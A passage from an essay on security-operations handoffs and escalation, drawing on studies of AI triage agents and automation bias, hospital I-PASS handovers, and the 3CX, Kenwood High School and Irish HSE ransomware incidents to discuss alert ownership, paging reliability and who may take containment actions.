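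The prompt probably caused some of the omissions, because it asked for two or three sentences that a junior colleague could understand, without technical words, code or dates. That may suit a manager or lawyer reading about a closed incident, but a responder needs the times and the names of the machines. The human summaries had gaps too, and analysts judged the AI summary's coverage better in 41 per cent of comparisons. Newer models may well make fewer mistakes, so the percentages may be out of date, but the omissions are still a useful list of what to check for.

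Editing the drafts worked better than using them unchanged. Analysts corrected at least one factual error in 59 per cent of the drafts they edited. Two other analysts then preferred the edited version to the original human summary in 77 per cent of 150 comparisons, and the original in 11 per cent. However, the editors had the full ticket to check against. Someone on call reads the summary to avoid reading the ticket, so they can't tell whether a fact is missing.

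Writing can also help analysts check their work. One of Kramer and colleagues' participants valued writing summaries because it "forces me to zoom out of the details of a case" and confirm that the investigation had answered its original questions. A SOC that automates record-writing could keep some of this benefit by asking analysts to write the reason for their decision themselves.

### What hospitals have found about handovers

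Hospitals have more evidence on structured handovers. I-PASS is a checklist for doctors who hand patients over to the next shift. It covers illness severity, a patient summary, action items, situational awareness and contingency planning, and synthesis by the receiver, in which the incoming doctor restates the case and the plan.

Amy Starmer and colleagues introduced the I-PASS handoff programme at nine residency programmes for newly qualified doctors in the United States and Canada. According to *Addition of CORES to the I-PASS Handoff*, medical errors fell by 23 per cent and preventable harm to patients fell by 30 per cent. *Adapting the I-PASS Handoff Program for Emergency Department Inter-Shift Handoffs* gives a starting rate of 24 errors per 100 admissions, so a 23 per cent reduction would prevent five or six errors per 100 admissions.

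The study was not a randomised trial, so other changes at the hospitals may explain part of the improvement. The programmes also introduced training and an electronic handover tool, which makes it hard to credit the checklist alone. In a later study, *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention*, Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues (2022) reviewed 705 electronic handovers. Eighteen months after the intervention, the handovers had improved on eight of nine quality measures, but readmission rates had not changed significantly. Better records may not improve outcomes, or may improve them too little for a study of that size to detect.

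The argument for structured hand-offs applies fairly well to security. *Secondary analysis of hand-offs in internal medicine using the I-PASS mnemonic* describes the start of a night shift as particularly critical, because the doctor takes on more patients, knows few of them and has less supervision. An analyst on call at night is in much the same position. In both jobs, a fixed list of fields makes it harder to forget something.

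Security teams may find the format easier to follow than hospitals do. Hospitals struggle to keep staff using I-PASS, although *Addition of CORES to the I-PASS Handoff* cites a 2016 study in which an electronic tool raised trainees' compliance from 73 to 96 per cent and halved communication errors. Software can fill in the same fields every time, and engineers can stop it from sending a record with an empty field, but they still need to check that the entries are true.

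The receiver's restatement is harder to copy. A doctor who hears a colleague repeat the plan wrongly can correct it on the spot. If an analyst wrote "disabling Okafor's account, will restart payroll by hand", software could check that this is the right account but may not recognise a subtler misunderstanding. Doctors handing over a patient also usually agree that the patient is ill, while a security analyst often has to decide whether there is a problem, and I-PASS offers little help with that judgement.

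### How a verdict changes the analyst's judgement

Most AI triage agents include a verdict in the record. This creates a risk of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's judgement without enough checking. Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, tested its effect at Microsoft. The company's agent reads emails that employees have reported as suspicious and judges each one malicious or benign. In the trial, 167 security analysts from outside the company each sorted 25 of these emails, in one of three groups:

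- 52 analysts worked without the agent, on emails in random order.
- 56 analysts saw the agent's verdicts and explanations, with the emails it judged malicious at the front of the queue.
- 59 analysts had the same sorted queue, but saw no verdicts and did not know that an agent had sorted it.

The agent had judged all 93 emails in the original collection correctly, so Bono planted two errors in each analyst's queue, an attack labelled benign and a harmless email labelled malicious. The explanations for these verdicts did not obviously conflict with the emails. Bono told the analysts who had the agent that about 80 per cent of its malicious verdicts and 95 per cent of its benign verdicts were correct. Analysts earned more for being fast and accurate, and catching an attack counted four times as much as clearing a harmless email.

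The analysts without the agent judged the same kinds of email but saw no verdicts:

| Email and agent's verdict | Analysts' response | With the agent | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack, wrongly judged benign | Missed it | 46% | 17% |
| Harmless, wrongly judged malicious | Called it malicious | 54% | 48% |
| Attack, correctly judged malicious | Caught it | 88% | 82% |
| Harmless, correctly judged benign | Cleared it | 86% | 65% |

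Analysts who saw a false benign verdict were nearly three times as likely to miss the attack. Each analyst saw only one such error, so the result rests on about 26 misses among 56 people and 9 among 52. With such small groups, the true difference in miss rates could plausibly be between 12 and 46 percentage points. Some of the difference may also come from the sorted queue, because analysts with the agent reached the hidden attack after a run of emails that mostly looked harmless. Results from the group that had the sorted queue but no verdicts could have separated the two effects, but Bono compares miss rates only between the other two groups.

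Bono concludes that analysts did not rubber-stamp malicious verdicts, because the difference between 54 and 48 per cent was not statistically significant. Analysts with the agent also spent 53 per cent longer on malicious emails than those without it. But the trial was too small to rule out a substantial effect. The true difference could plausibly range from 13 points in favour of the group with the agent to 25 points against it. All the false malicious verdicts came from five emails.

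The more practical problem is that about half of each group called these harmless emails malicious. If similar analysts had to approve containment, they would approve it for about half of the false alarms of this kind. An organisation that relies on a person to prevent needless disruption should therefore also make containment easy to reverse.

When the agent made no mistakes and analysts read only the emails it judged malicious, they found 6.5 times as many attacks per minute as the group without it. The figure fell to 3.1 times under the assumption that a fifth of the emails were attacks, the agent missed a fifth of them and a fifth of its malicious verdicts were wrong. In both cases, about 83 per cent of the gain came from skipping the emails the agent had cleared, and the rest came from its verdicts and explanations.

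### Should people review benign verdicts?

Bono concludes that analysts should not read the emails that the agent judges benign. Analysts tend to agree with those verdicts, so reading the emails takes time and adds little protection. Microsoft's product already closes such emails without an analyst reading them.

This is a good argument when the agent rarely misses an attack. But if it misses a fifth of them, as in Bono's harsher assumptions, even a weak check helps. Analysts who saw a false benign verdict still caught 54 per cent of the attacks. At the trial's rates, analysts who read only the malicious verdicts would catch about 70 per cent of all attacks, and analysts who also read the benign ones would catch about 81 per cent.

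The same results also support a different conclusion, that people should review the cases the agent judged benign without seeing its verdicts. Analysts without the agent caught 83 per cent of the attacks that it had supposedly cleared. If blind review worked equally well, the share of all attacks caught would rise to about 87 per cent. Bono did not test this arrangement, and the estimate assumes that analysts reviewing closed cases would perform like those who worked without the agent from the start.

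A blind review would also produce more false alarms, because seeing the agent's correct verdicts helped analysts clear harmless emails. Suppose an agent closes 1,000 emails and 50 of them are attacks, which matches the 95 per cent accuracy that Bono told analysts to expect. The trial's rates would then give these results:

| Review of closed emails | Attacks caught (of 50) | Harmless emails flagged (of 950) |
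|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| With the verdict in view | 27 | 133 |
| Blind | 41 | 333 |

Hiding the verdict catches 14 more attacks and flags 200 more harmless emails, or about 14 false alarms for each extra attack. That ratio could be acceptable. But if only one of the 1,000 closed emails were an attack, each extra attack caught would bring more than 700 extra false alarms, and few organisations could sustain a blind review of everything.

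Under Microsoft's policy, nobody in the escalation path can correct a wrongly closed alert, so the agent's miss rate limits how well the whole path can perform, however quickly people answer their pages. Miss rates differ so much between AI agents that an organisation should measure its own agent's rate, for example with planted errors, before it stops reviewing closures.

Each week, the SOC could take a sample of closed alerts, remove the verdicts and explanations, and mix the alerts into the live queue. They need to be mixed in because an analyst given only closed alerts would know what the agent had decided. Reviewers should search the original logs themselves and record their own judgement before seeing the agent's. If they only read evidence that the agent selected, they may repeat its mistake even without seeing its verdict.

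The two approaches can be combined by letting an agent close most alerts on its own while people review a sample without seeing its verdicts, with alerts from critical systems sampled at a higher rate. The trial gives the least support to having analysts approve every benign verdict with the agent's answer in front of them, since that takes the most time and still misses nearly half of the agent's mistakes.

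A blind check is less practical for urgent pages. The analyst knows from the page that the software has flagged a possible attack, and may not have time to investigate from scratch. It helps if the page includes evidence the analyst can check quickly.

### Evidence that analysts can check quickly

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026), a study at the University of South Florida, followed how analysts used an AI agent in their daily work. The researchers spent 14 months in the SOC of a large university, where two of them worked shifts as tier 1 analysts. They built an agent called the Companion, which investigated an alert and drafted the report an analyst would otherwise write to close the ticket. It could only look things up, so a bad investigation could waste time but could not disable an account or cut off a computer.

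Other analysts could use the Companion during the last four months. Six of them used it on the 108 tickets in the study, and three of those six handled 100 of the tickets. They reused some or all of its draft in 91 per cent of cases, but kept its verdict in only 67 per cent and its recommendation in 69 per cent. They often filed the evidence almost unchanged and deleted the proposed action. Counting reused text would therefore overstate how often analysts accepted the Companion's verdicts and recommendations.

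Hardly anyone used the first version of the Companion. It reported its search results as text, which analysts did not trust even when the results were correct. One analyst insisted on repeating every search by hand, which removed any reason to use the agent. At the end of May the researchers added screenshots of the pages where the Companion had looked things up. Analysts' use of it rose from 1.4 per cent of the SOC's tickets in the first four weeks to 47.9 per cent in the last four.

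The screenshots helped because the language model could not have made them up. A model can invent a claim that an address has a bad reputation, so the analyst has to repeat the search to check it. The Companion's screenshots came from a separate browser program that opened the source's own page, so analysts could confirm the result at a glance. Analysts also already attached such screenshots to their own reports. The growth may also be partly due to analysts learning to customise the Companion's instructions and the researchers later improving its report layout.

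A screenshot can confirm what a search returned, but not whether it was the right search. On 12 tickets, the Companion failed to identify the device, the user or the contents of the traffic, and analysts had to supply the missing information. In another case, it named a suspicious web address that appeared in neither the alert nor any search result. The analyst discovered this only by asking where the address had come from. A handoff record should link each important claim to its source, so that a claim without one is easy to notice.

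The Companion and the analyst disagreed outright on seven tickets, and each time the Companion judged the alert malicious while the analyst closed it as benign. Banstola and colleagues consider only one of these a clear AI error. In that case, the alert included a link to a known piece of malware as background reading, and the Companion reported the malware as if it were on the computer. The other six were judgement calls. Five depended on how much weight to give an internet address's clean reputation when the traffic matched a known attack pattern. In four of these, the firewall had already blocked the traffic, and the analysts saw no need for further action.

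Analysts were much less likely to challenge benign verdicts, and the study's counts imply that they kept all 38 of the Companion's. Nobody independently checked those verdicts. They may all have been correct, or analysts may have trusted them too readily, as analysts did in Microsoft's trial. The seven disagreements are therefore little evidence that analysts would catch attacks the Companion missed. Analysts also chose which tickets to give the Companion and may have avoided the ones they expected it to get wrong.

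The Companion expressed uncertainty on 40 tickets, and analysts closed 26 of these as benign. They often had local knowledge that the agent lacked. For example, 15 of the 26 alerts involved a tool for making a home computer reachable from the internet, which is common on a network full of students' own devices. Analysts also deleted the agent's expressions of doubt from 26 reports. Deleting them makes sense if the analyst has settled the question, but the report should then include the fact that settled it. Otherwise, the next person to read the ticket will see neither the doubt nor the reason for dismissing it.

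The time savings are less certain than the adoption figures. Banstola and colleagues estimate that the three main users saved 30 to 50 per cent of their time per ticket, but they compared measured times with the analysts' own estimates of how long tickets took by hand. One analyst took a median of 7.6 minutes with the Companion and estimated 15 without it. Another took 20.6 minutes with it and estimated 8 without it for a routine ticket and 20 to 30 for a complex one, so that analyst may have saved no time on routine tickets. The measured times include interruptions, which would make the savings look smaller. If analysts chose easier tickets for the Companion, the savings would look larger.

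### When people dismiss a correct alert

People can also trust an alert too little. In March 2023, attackers hid malicious code in the desktop app of 3CX, whose internet phone software for offices had more than 600,000 customers. The infected version carried a valid digital signature from 3CX, so it looked like an ordinary update.

Several security products caught the compromised 3CX desktop app. SentinelOne (2023) saw a jump in alerts about the app's behaviour from 22 March, and its software automatically quarantined the app. TechTarget's *3CX desktop app compromised, abused in supply chain attack* reports that customers raised the problem on 3CX's forum, where moderators appeared to blame an error by SentinelOne and told customers to contact that company. In a mailing-list thread that includes Jrandombob's *Critical 3CX Windows/Mac hack* (2023), network operators noted with alarm that some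 users had decided to exempt the app from their security software.

3CX made a similar mistake with alerts about its internet phone app. In CyberScoop's *‘They outsmarted us.’ 3CX CEO acknowledges mistakes handling potential supply chain cyberattack*, chief executive Nick Galea explained that security products often flagged such apps by mistake, so "we didn't take it that seriously". The company uploaded the app to VirusTotal, a website that scans files with many antivirus programs, and none of them flagged it. 3CX repeated the check a few days later and got the same result, Galea told The Register in an email quoted in Vumetric's *3CX thought supply chain attack was a false positive* (2023). 3CX grasped how serious the problem was only after CrowdStrike reported the attack on 29 March, a week after SentinelOne's alerts began to rise.

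The company checked the alert, but its check could not show whether the alert was correct. SentinelOne's software had reacted to what the app did when it ran, whereas antivirus scans mostly recognise files that resemble known malware, so they can easily miss new malicious code inside a signed app. According to the security company Elastic, the malware also waited about seven days after installation before downloading more files and contacting the attackers' servers, so someone who tested a fresh copy could have seen nothing wrong.

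Past false alarms gave 3CX a reason to doubt the alert, but this time products from several companies were flagging the same app, and many customers reported the problem within a few days. 3CX's staff also gave too much weight to another automated system that found nothing, much as the analysts in Microsoft's trial relied on false benign verdicts.

A better handoff record might have helped by describing the behaviour that triggered the alert and warning that a clean file scan would not rule out an attack. But the security companies did not always have that explanation ready. According to Palo Alto Networks' *The 3CX Supply Chain Attack*, the company's software blocked the update while customers complained that their call centres had stopped working. Its researchers needed almost a day to work out what the software had detected, and some customers overrode the block.

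Those customers had to choose between keeping their phones working and heeding a warning that nobody could yet explain. If an organisation allows overrides in such cases, it should limit each one to the affected app, name the person responsible and make it expire within a day or so. When it expires, someone has to look at the alert again, and by then other customers or the security company may have found the cause.

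## Reaching the right person and confirming they have responded

Even a good handoff record is useless until someone opens it. The record about D. Okafor's payroll account may be ready at 2.25 a.m., when everyone who could act on it is asleep. The paging system has to wake one of them and confirm that they are working on the case, well before the payroll job runs at 3.30.

### How a page moves along the chain

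A typical paging arrangement works like this:

1. The paging service looks up who owns this type of case. Suspicious sign-ins might belong to the identity team and infected servers to the infrastructure team, with the rota giving the name for tonight. Cases that fit no type need a named owner too, often the SOC's duty analyst.
2. The service pages that person by app, text message and phone call, from a number that rings even when the phone is on silent.
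3. A timer starts when the page goes out. If the owner has not acknowledged it after five minutes, the service pages a second person, and five minutes later a third.
4. The first person to acknowledge the page takes the case, and the service tells the others who has it.
5. If the case turns out to be an incident, that person calls in an incident commander, who assigns tasks, tracks what people have done and keeps managers informed. The commander usually leaves the technical work to others, because it is hard to read logs and coordinate six people at once.

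A shared mailbox or chat channel is a poor substitute for a named owner, because each person who reads the message can reasonably assume that someone else is dealing with it.

The waiting times should depend on the deadline. Three five-minute waits fit comfortably into the 65 minutes before Okafor's payroll job, but they would use half the time available against an attacker who needs 30 minutes. For fast attacks, it makes sense to page everyone at once. The fourth step then matters more, because two people who both think they own the case may work against each other. One might disable the account while the other is leaving it open to watch the intruder.

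### Delivery, acknowledgement and understanding

A paging service may log that it sent a page at 2.25 and that somebody pressed "acknowledge" at 2.27, but neither entry proves that anyone is working on the case. Delivery, acknowledgement and understanding can fail separately, and each failure needs a different remedy.

| Event | Evidence that it happened | Remedy if it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery | The phone returns a receipt, or the call connects | Try the same person through another channel |
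| Acknowledgement | The person presses a button, or a key during the call | Page the next person |
| Understanding | The person writes down what they think is happening and what they will do next | Phone them, or add a second person |

A text message marked "sent" may only have reached the phone company. A call that connects may have reached voicemail, which is why paging services ask for a key press. But somebody half asleep can press the key and go back to sleep, and the service then stops paging other people even though nobody is responding.

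A second timer can catch this. If the owner has not written a first note within, say, ten minutes of acknowledging the page, the service also pages the next person. This will sometimes interrupt an analyst who is investigating and has not stopped to type.

Understanding is the hardest of the three to confirm, because the person may be awake and working on the alarm but have misunderstood it. The analyst's first note can confirm understanding, as the incoming doctor's restatement does in I-PASS, but only if it goes back to whoever raised the alarm.

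### When everyone misses the page

Suppose the first two people on the list each miss 20 per cent of pages and the third misses 10 per cent. If their misses are independent, the chance that nobody answers is

$$0.2 \times 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.004$$

or 0.4 per cent. A team that sends 1,000 pages a year should expect about four to go unanswered.

This assumes that every page reaches a phone. Suppose there is also a 1 per cent chance of a fault that stops all three pages, such as an outage at the paging company or at the phone network that all three people use. The chance that nobody answers becomes

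$$0.01 + 0.99 \times 0.004 \approx 0.014$$

or about 1.4 per cent. The obvious response is to add a fourth person to the list, but that does little good, because the fault silences the fourth phone as well. A second channel helps much more:

| Arrangement | Unanswered pages per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Three people, no shared fault | 4 |
| Three people, 1% chance of a shared fault | 14 |
| Same fault, plus a fourth person who misses 10% of pages | 10 |
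| Same fault, three people, plus a backup channel that works in nine faults out of ten | 5 |

People's misses are not fully independent either. Suppose that on one night in 20, a shared event such as an office party gives each of the three an even chance of missing a page. Even if each person's overall miss rate stays the same, the chance that all three miss rises from 0.4 to about 0.9 per cent.

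The 1 per cent figure is probably too optimistic for a channel inside the network during a serious attack. It averages over all pages, most of which are sent when the network is working normally. An attacker can cause an outage by encrypting the mail server when the defenders most need to reach each other, and the defenders can cause one themselves by disconnecting the network to stop the attack.

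A backup channel has to run outside the organisation's network and accept logins that don't depend on the organisation's account system. A paging app that staff open with their normal work accounts is unsuitable, because the organisation may have to disable those accounts. Staff also need each other's phone numbers on paper or on their own phones. To catch a failure on the sending side, the monitoring system can send a signal every minute to an outside service, which phones the duty analyst when the signals stop.

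### A cancelled alert at Kenwood High School

An alert can also cause harm if the people who received it miss its cancellation. On 20 October 2025, police with guns drawn handcuffed a 16-year-old outside Kenwood High School in Maryland, 17 minutes after reviewers had cancelled the alert about him.

The alert came from Omnilert, which searches school camera images for objects that look like guns. According to *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026), the software company's staff look at possible weapons first and forward some of them to the school district. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) says that trained safety staff should then validate or cancel the alert, and notify the police if they validate it. Other administrators and staff also receive alerts and cancellations, but only "for awareness purposes".

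The district gives this timeline for the evening:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7.04 p.m. | Omnilert issues the alert. |
| 7.05 to 7.06 | Two district safety officials and a police representative review the alert and cancel it. |
| 7.17 | The principal reports the alert to the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school. School hours are over, so the officer calls the local precinct. |
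| 7.23 | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon. |

The student, Taki Allen, had been eating Doritos after football practice. Allen says in WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* that about eight police cars arrived and officers got out with their guns pointed at him. They ordered him to his knees and handcuffed him.

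Maryland's inspector general for education investigated and published a report in November 2025. The Banner, a Baltimore news outlet, reports that 15 people received the notification, five from the school system and ten from the police. The principal received it as a text message, followed the link to a video and paused it to enlarge the image. The cancellation came in a separate text message. The inspector general found that a person could overlook that message while zooming in on a phone.

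The principal told investigators that they had watched the video, tried to contact safety staff and spoken with the police before noticing the cancellation. By then, officers had cleared the school grounds. If the principal tried to reach safety staff before calling the resource officer, they had used the route the district expects administrators to use and got no answer. In that case, calling a police officer about what looked like a student with a gun was understandable.

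The inspector general also found that the system had reacted to the position and angle of Allen's hand and had shown no racial bias. Allen's grandfather still believes bias played a part. The district said it had trained administrators in person before switching the system on, but investigators could not confirm this because nobody produced attendance records.

The report made three main recommendations:

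- The district's safety office should review how many people receive alerts.
- Staff should use the Omnilert app instead of text messages, so that everyone sees an alert in the same format.
- School executives and the county police should train together on the notification rules twice a year.

The district accepted the recommendations and said it had retrained all administrators and its police partners that November.

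Of the three, the app addresses the cause most directly, provided its alert screen also shows cancellations. More training might have reminded the principal whom to call, but the screen the principal was looking at still would not have shown the cancellation.

### Did the system work as intended?

In Government Technology's *AI Monitoring Mistake at Baltimore Schools Sparks Controversy*, district superintendent Myriam Rogers said the program "did what it was supposed to do" by alerting staff, who then checked the image. Omnilert called the alert a false positive but said the system had responded as designed.

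This is a reasonable description of the first two minutes, when the software flagged a doubtful case and the reviewers correctly dismissed it almost at once. But the district had also chosen to send the unreviewed alert to people who were not supposed to act on it, and nothing in the system stopped them from acting. The escalation path therefore failed if it extends to the officers' arrival.

The inspector general seems to have taken the wider view. Matthews reports that investigators found that weaknesses in school procedures allowed cancelled alerts to reach the police as potential active threats. According to WMAR, the inspector general also warned that the district loses control over alert notifications once the police are involved. County councilman Julian Jones, a former fire chief, told The Banner that "when something really, really bad happens, you have multiple failure points."

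Four students sued Omnilert, the county, school officials and police officers in November 2026. They seek damages and a court order to stop the district and police from using Omnilert until adequate verification procedures and training are in place. They allege that officers handcuffed all four of them, and that the principal had sent the resource officer a screenshot of the original footage. No court has yet ruled on these claims.

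### Designing the cancellation

The case suggests several rules for any system that can withdraw an alert, including those that watch computers.

Everyone should see the same status for a case. At Kenwood, the alert and its cancellation were separate messages, so a person could read the first without the second. The link in the original message should lead to a page that always shows the current state of the case. Anyone who opened such a page after 7.06 would have seen the word "cancelled", the time and the reviewer's name. Screenshots are useful as evidence of what a search returned, but a screenshot of an alert still looks urgent after the case is closed, so anyone passing on a live case should forward the link.

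A cancellation needs to be at least as prominent as the alert. If the alert made a phone ring, the cancellation should make it ring too, and it should cover the enlarged image instead of appearing behind it. This matters because cancellation was the usual outcome at this district. Matthews reports that fewer than 1 per cent of the alerts forwarded to the district over two years required a call to the police. The company's monitoring had already filtered out 96 per cent of what the software flagged, so fewer than about 1 in 2,500 of the original detections required the police.

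The system should also track who has seen the cancellation. Suppose each recipient has a 5 per cent chance of missing it. With 15 recipients, the chance that at least one person misses it is

$$1 - 0.95^{15} \approx 0.54$$

With three recipients it would be 14 per cent. Most people who miss a cancellation do nothing, so harm is rare, but the district had sent thousands of alerts. The system could phone anyone who has opened the alert but not the cancellation. At Kenwood, that would have left 11 minutes to reach the principal.

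Each message should make clear whether its recipient is being informed or asked to decide. The district's procedures made this distinction, but the principal's text message apparently did not make it clear enough. A better message might read: "Possible weapon, under review by the safety office. Decision expected by 7.07. To reach the reviewer, call this number." Somebody has to answer that number, so it needs a backup responder, just as a page does.

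A stricter rule would withhold the alert from principals until the reviewers had decided. That would probably have prevented the Kenwood incident, but during a real shooting it would delay a lockdown by two minutes. Sending the alert immediately with its status attached seems the better compromise, because a principal can lock the doors on weak evidence and unlock them soon after, while an armed response is much harder to reverse.

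For the same reason, the last person involved before a drastic step should check the alert's status again. A police representative had helped cancel the alert at 7.06, yet 11 minutes later the precinct received it as a fresh report. A dispatcher with access to the shared page could have checked it while the officers were still driving. In a SOC, software should likewise reread the status of a case just before it disables an account or isolates a server, in case somebody has closed the case since the analyst opened it.

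### Unowned warnings at the Irish health service

The Health Service Executive (HSE) runs Ireland's public health services. In 2021 it had about 4,000 locations and more than 70,000 computers and other devices. On 14 May that year, criminals encrypted much of its network. They had been inside it for eight weeks, and there had been at least six warnings. PwC's *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021), an independent review that the HSE's board commissioned, reconstructs what happened to each warning.

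The attack began on 18 March, when an employee opened an infected Excel file emailed two days earlier. On 23 March, the attacker made sure they would keep access to the computer after a restart. Most of the warnings that followed concerned Cobalt Strike, a commercial security-testing tool that ransomware groups often use to control machines they have broken into.

| Date | Warning | Who received it | Response |
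|---|---|---|---|
| 31 March | HSE antivirus software detects Cobalt Strike and a password-stealing tool on the first infected computer | No recipient recorded | None. The software was set to monitor, so it blocked nothing. |
| 7 May | The antivirus software detects Cobalt Strike on six servers | Nobody at the HSE noticed until 12 May | None |
| 10 May | A hospital's antivirus software detects Cobalt Strike on two systems | The hospital, which asked its security supplier for advice | The supplier said the risk was low, and the hospital did not investigate. |
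| 12 May | The HSE's security supplier emails about alerts on two servers and asks for a full scan | The HSE's security operations team | The HSE ran the scans and confirmed this the same day. |
| 12 May, late evening | Another hospital reports a compromise and suspects that it comes from the HSE | The HSE's chief information officer's department | The HSE investigated and concluded that the hospital was the source. |
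| 13 May | The supplier emails again about unhandled threats on at least 16 systems since 7 May | The HSE's security operations team | The team asked colleagues to restart the servers. |

The first two warnings never reached anyone. The antivirus software logged its detections, but nobody was watching for them, and no page went out.

The later warnings are more instructive because people received them, replied and acted. The 12 May email got an acknowledgement the same day, so a paging service would have logged it as a success. But the HSE's staff misunderstood the warnings, treating signs of a human intruder as an ordinary virus or a fault. A scan looks for files, and restarting a server does not remove an attacker who has set up access that survives restarts, as this one had on the first computer.

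Repeating the message back to the sender would probably not have helped with the supplier's first email, since the supplier had asked for a scan, but it could have helped with the hospital's. *Financial impact of cyber security attack*, a report by Ireland's Comptroller and Auditor General, identifies the hospital as Beaumont. Its staff had asked the HSE about two internet addresses. The HSE found that both belonged to its own servers but decided, in an email between its own teams, that it was "under threat from Hospital A, not the other way round". Beaumont already suspected that the threat came from the HSE, so its staff would have had good reason to object if the HSE had sent them that conclusion to check.

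The advice to the first hospital was wrong for a different reason. The hospital's supplier judged the risk low because it believed the antivirus software had dealt with the threat, but PwC found that the software had failed to quarantine the malicious files. As in the 3CX case, an investigation ended too early because an automated system's output seemed reassuring. The attacker later encrypted systems at that hospital.

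### Who should have owned the warnings?

The HSE had no SOC and no chief information security officer, the executive normally responsible for an organisation's security. It had about 15 full-time security posts, two of them held by students, and most of the staff in them had general IT backgrounds. One employee told PwC that "security is not in my job description but I do it part time". The HSE's information security manager was busy with the COVID-19 vaccination system.

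The warnings also went to different teams, the supplier's to security operations and Beaumont's to the chief information officer's department. PwC found that the HSE never linked Beaumont's report to the antivirus detections. Someone with both messages in one case file would have seen that the hospital was complaining about HSE servers in the same week that the HSE's own software was finding attack tools on its servers, and might have doubted that Beaumont was to blame.

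PwC attributes the weak response partly to a lack of expertise, so a named owner might not have solved the problem. An owner who did not recognise Cobalt Strike might have ordered the same scan. But two other organisations received warnings that week and stopped most of the attack with outside help. Beaumont called in an incident-response firm on 12 May, reset 4,500 passwords and changed its firewall settings. The Department of Health heard from its monitoring company, Sophos, on 13 May. That day it contacted the national cyber security centre, hired Grant Thornton and installed new protective software, which blocked the ransomware on most of its systems.

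The HSE also had an outside incident-response service under contract and did not call it. Someone with little expertise can make that call if it is clearly their job. An organisation with few specialists could write down in advance that any sign of Cobalt Strike on a server counts as an incident and that the owner must phone the outside firm within the hour.

The HSE still had time to act when Beaumont's first email arrived at 11.36 p.m. on 12 May, more than 25 hours before the attacker launched the ransomware at about 1 a.m. on 14 May. PwC judges that the HSE would probably have prevented the widespread encryption if it had responded as Beaumont and the Department of Health did. The HSE's network was much larger than theirs, so one day might not have been enough to protect all of it. The six days after the first server alerts would have given it a much better chance.

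### When email and phones stop working

Nobody at the HSE received an automated page on the night of the attack. The first hospitals phoned its service desk at 2.50 a.m., nearly two hours after the encryption began. Staff found encrypted servers in the data centre at 4.36 and declared a critical incident five minutes later. On a call at 5.10, they decided to cut the health network's connections, and then they switched off all HSE systems.

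Shutting everything down removed the attacker's access, but it also cut off the HSE's email and networked phone lines, so staff turned to mobile and analogue phones, fax machines and meetings in person. PwC found that the organisation had no agreed and tested backup channel, no central list of contact details for all staff and no offline copies of key documents such as network diagrams. Responders then used several messaging platforms at once, which confused people and made it harder to reach each other.

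The recovery of basic communications took days:

- The HSE texted all its work phones at 2 p.m. on the first day, 13 hours after the encryption began.
- Senior managers received clean mailboxes on 15 May.
- From 19 May, the first staff received clean laptops, and the HSE let staff use personal email and devices to coordinate the response.

The mobile phone network worked throughout, so the HSE had a backup channel from the start. But it had no list of people to call and no plan for using the channel, both of which would have taken very little effort to prepare.

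PwC recommends call trees, in which each person phones a few others, and a secure messaging service outside the HSE's network. Call trees need little technology, but if one person doesn't answer, the message may not reach anyone below them. Each caller should have a substitute, and the last people on each branch should report back to the organiser, who can then see which branches failed.

An outside channel is worth using even while email still works, because an attacker may be able to read emails about a planned shutdown and learn when to expect it. The investigation found that the attack had exposed email data at the HSE or hospitals connected to it.

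The ransomware also encrypted the server that collected the HSE's antivirus alerts, and nobody could recover it. Investigators therefore could not establish which detections had reached the central console in the weeks before the attack. A paging service outside the network would have kept its own log of who received each warning and when.

The state auditor puts the HSE's 2021 costs from the attack at 51 million euros, not counting staff time or the costs of independently run hospitals. By 21 September, more than four months after the attack, the HSE had restored all but 12 of its 1,087 applications.

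### Letting anyone raise an alarm while one person decides

At Kenwood, somebody acted on an alarm after the responsible people had withdrawn it. At the HSE, nobody was responsible for several genuine alarms. The obvious remedies conflict. A school that wants to avoid another Kenwood will send alerts to fewer people and discourage them from acting on their own. A health service that wants to avoid another ransomware attack will encourage every hospital and supplier to report concerns, and will want somebody to act even if the usual person is missing.

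An organisation can do both if it separates raising an alarm from deciding what to do about it. Anyone may add information, and each addition goes into the same case file and pages the same owner. Only the owner, or the next person on the list if the owner doesn't answer, may decide on the response. The Kenwood principal's worry would have gone back to the reviewers, who had already seen the image and could have answered in a few seconds. Beaumont's report would have gone into the same file as the supplier's emails.

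This arrangement gives the owner a lot of influence, and owners make mistakes. The HSE's staff investigated Beaumont's report but reached the wrong conclusion. People who raise an alarm should be able to see how the owner resolved it and reopen the case if they disagree. Reopening it should page someone other than the person who closed it. Some objections will be wrong and will wake a second person unnecessarily. But at the HSE, one successful objection on the afternoon of 13 May would have left about 12 hours to call for help.

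## Who may act, and what the system does while it waits

An analyst who has answered the page and understood the case may still lack permission to act on it. In the earlier night-time example, the attacker reached the file servers while the analyst waited for a manager's approval. An organisation can remove that wait by deciding beforehand what the software or the duty analyst may do alone. It also has to choose a timeout default, which is what the software does if a case needs a person and nobody answers.

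### Sorting actions by how easily people can undo them

Two things largely determine who should control an action: how long it takes to undo, and how many people suffer if it was a mistake. A mid-sized company might sort its actions like this:

| Action | Time to undo | Who suffers from a mistake | Who may take it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block a known malicious web address | Seconds | Hardly anyone | Software, with a weekly review of a sample |
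| Sign a user out everywhere | A minute | One person | Software, with a weekly review of a sample |
| Isolate a laptop | Minutes | One person | Software, which pages the duty analyst at once |
| Disable an employee's account | Minutes, plus restarting any jobs | One person, and anyone who relies on those jobs | Software for ordinary accounts, the duty analyst for the rest |
| Isolate a shared server | An hour to a day | A department | Duty analyst |
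| Shut down payments or part of the network | Hours to days | Customers | Incident commander or a named deputy |
| Wipe a computer | Impossible without a backup | Its owner | A person, in every case |

An estimate of how long an action takes to undo should account for its consequences. Re-enabling D. Okafor's account takes two minutes, but if the payroll job misses its slot at the bank while the account is disabled, the staff get their wages late. Actions that nobody can undo are rarely urgent. Software can isolate an infected computer in seconds, so the decision to wipe it can wait until morning.

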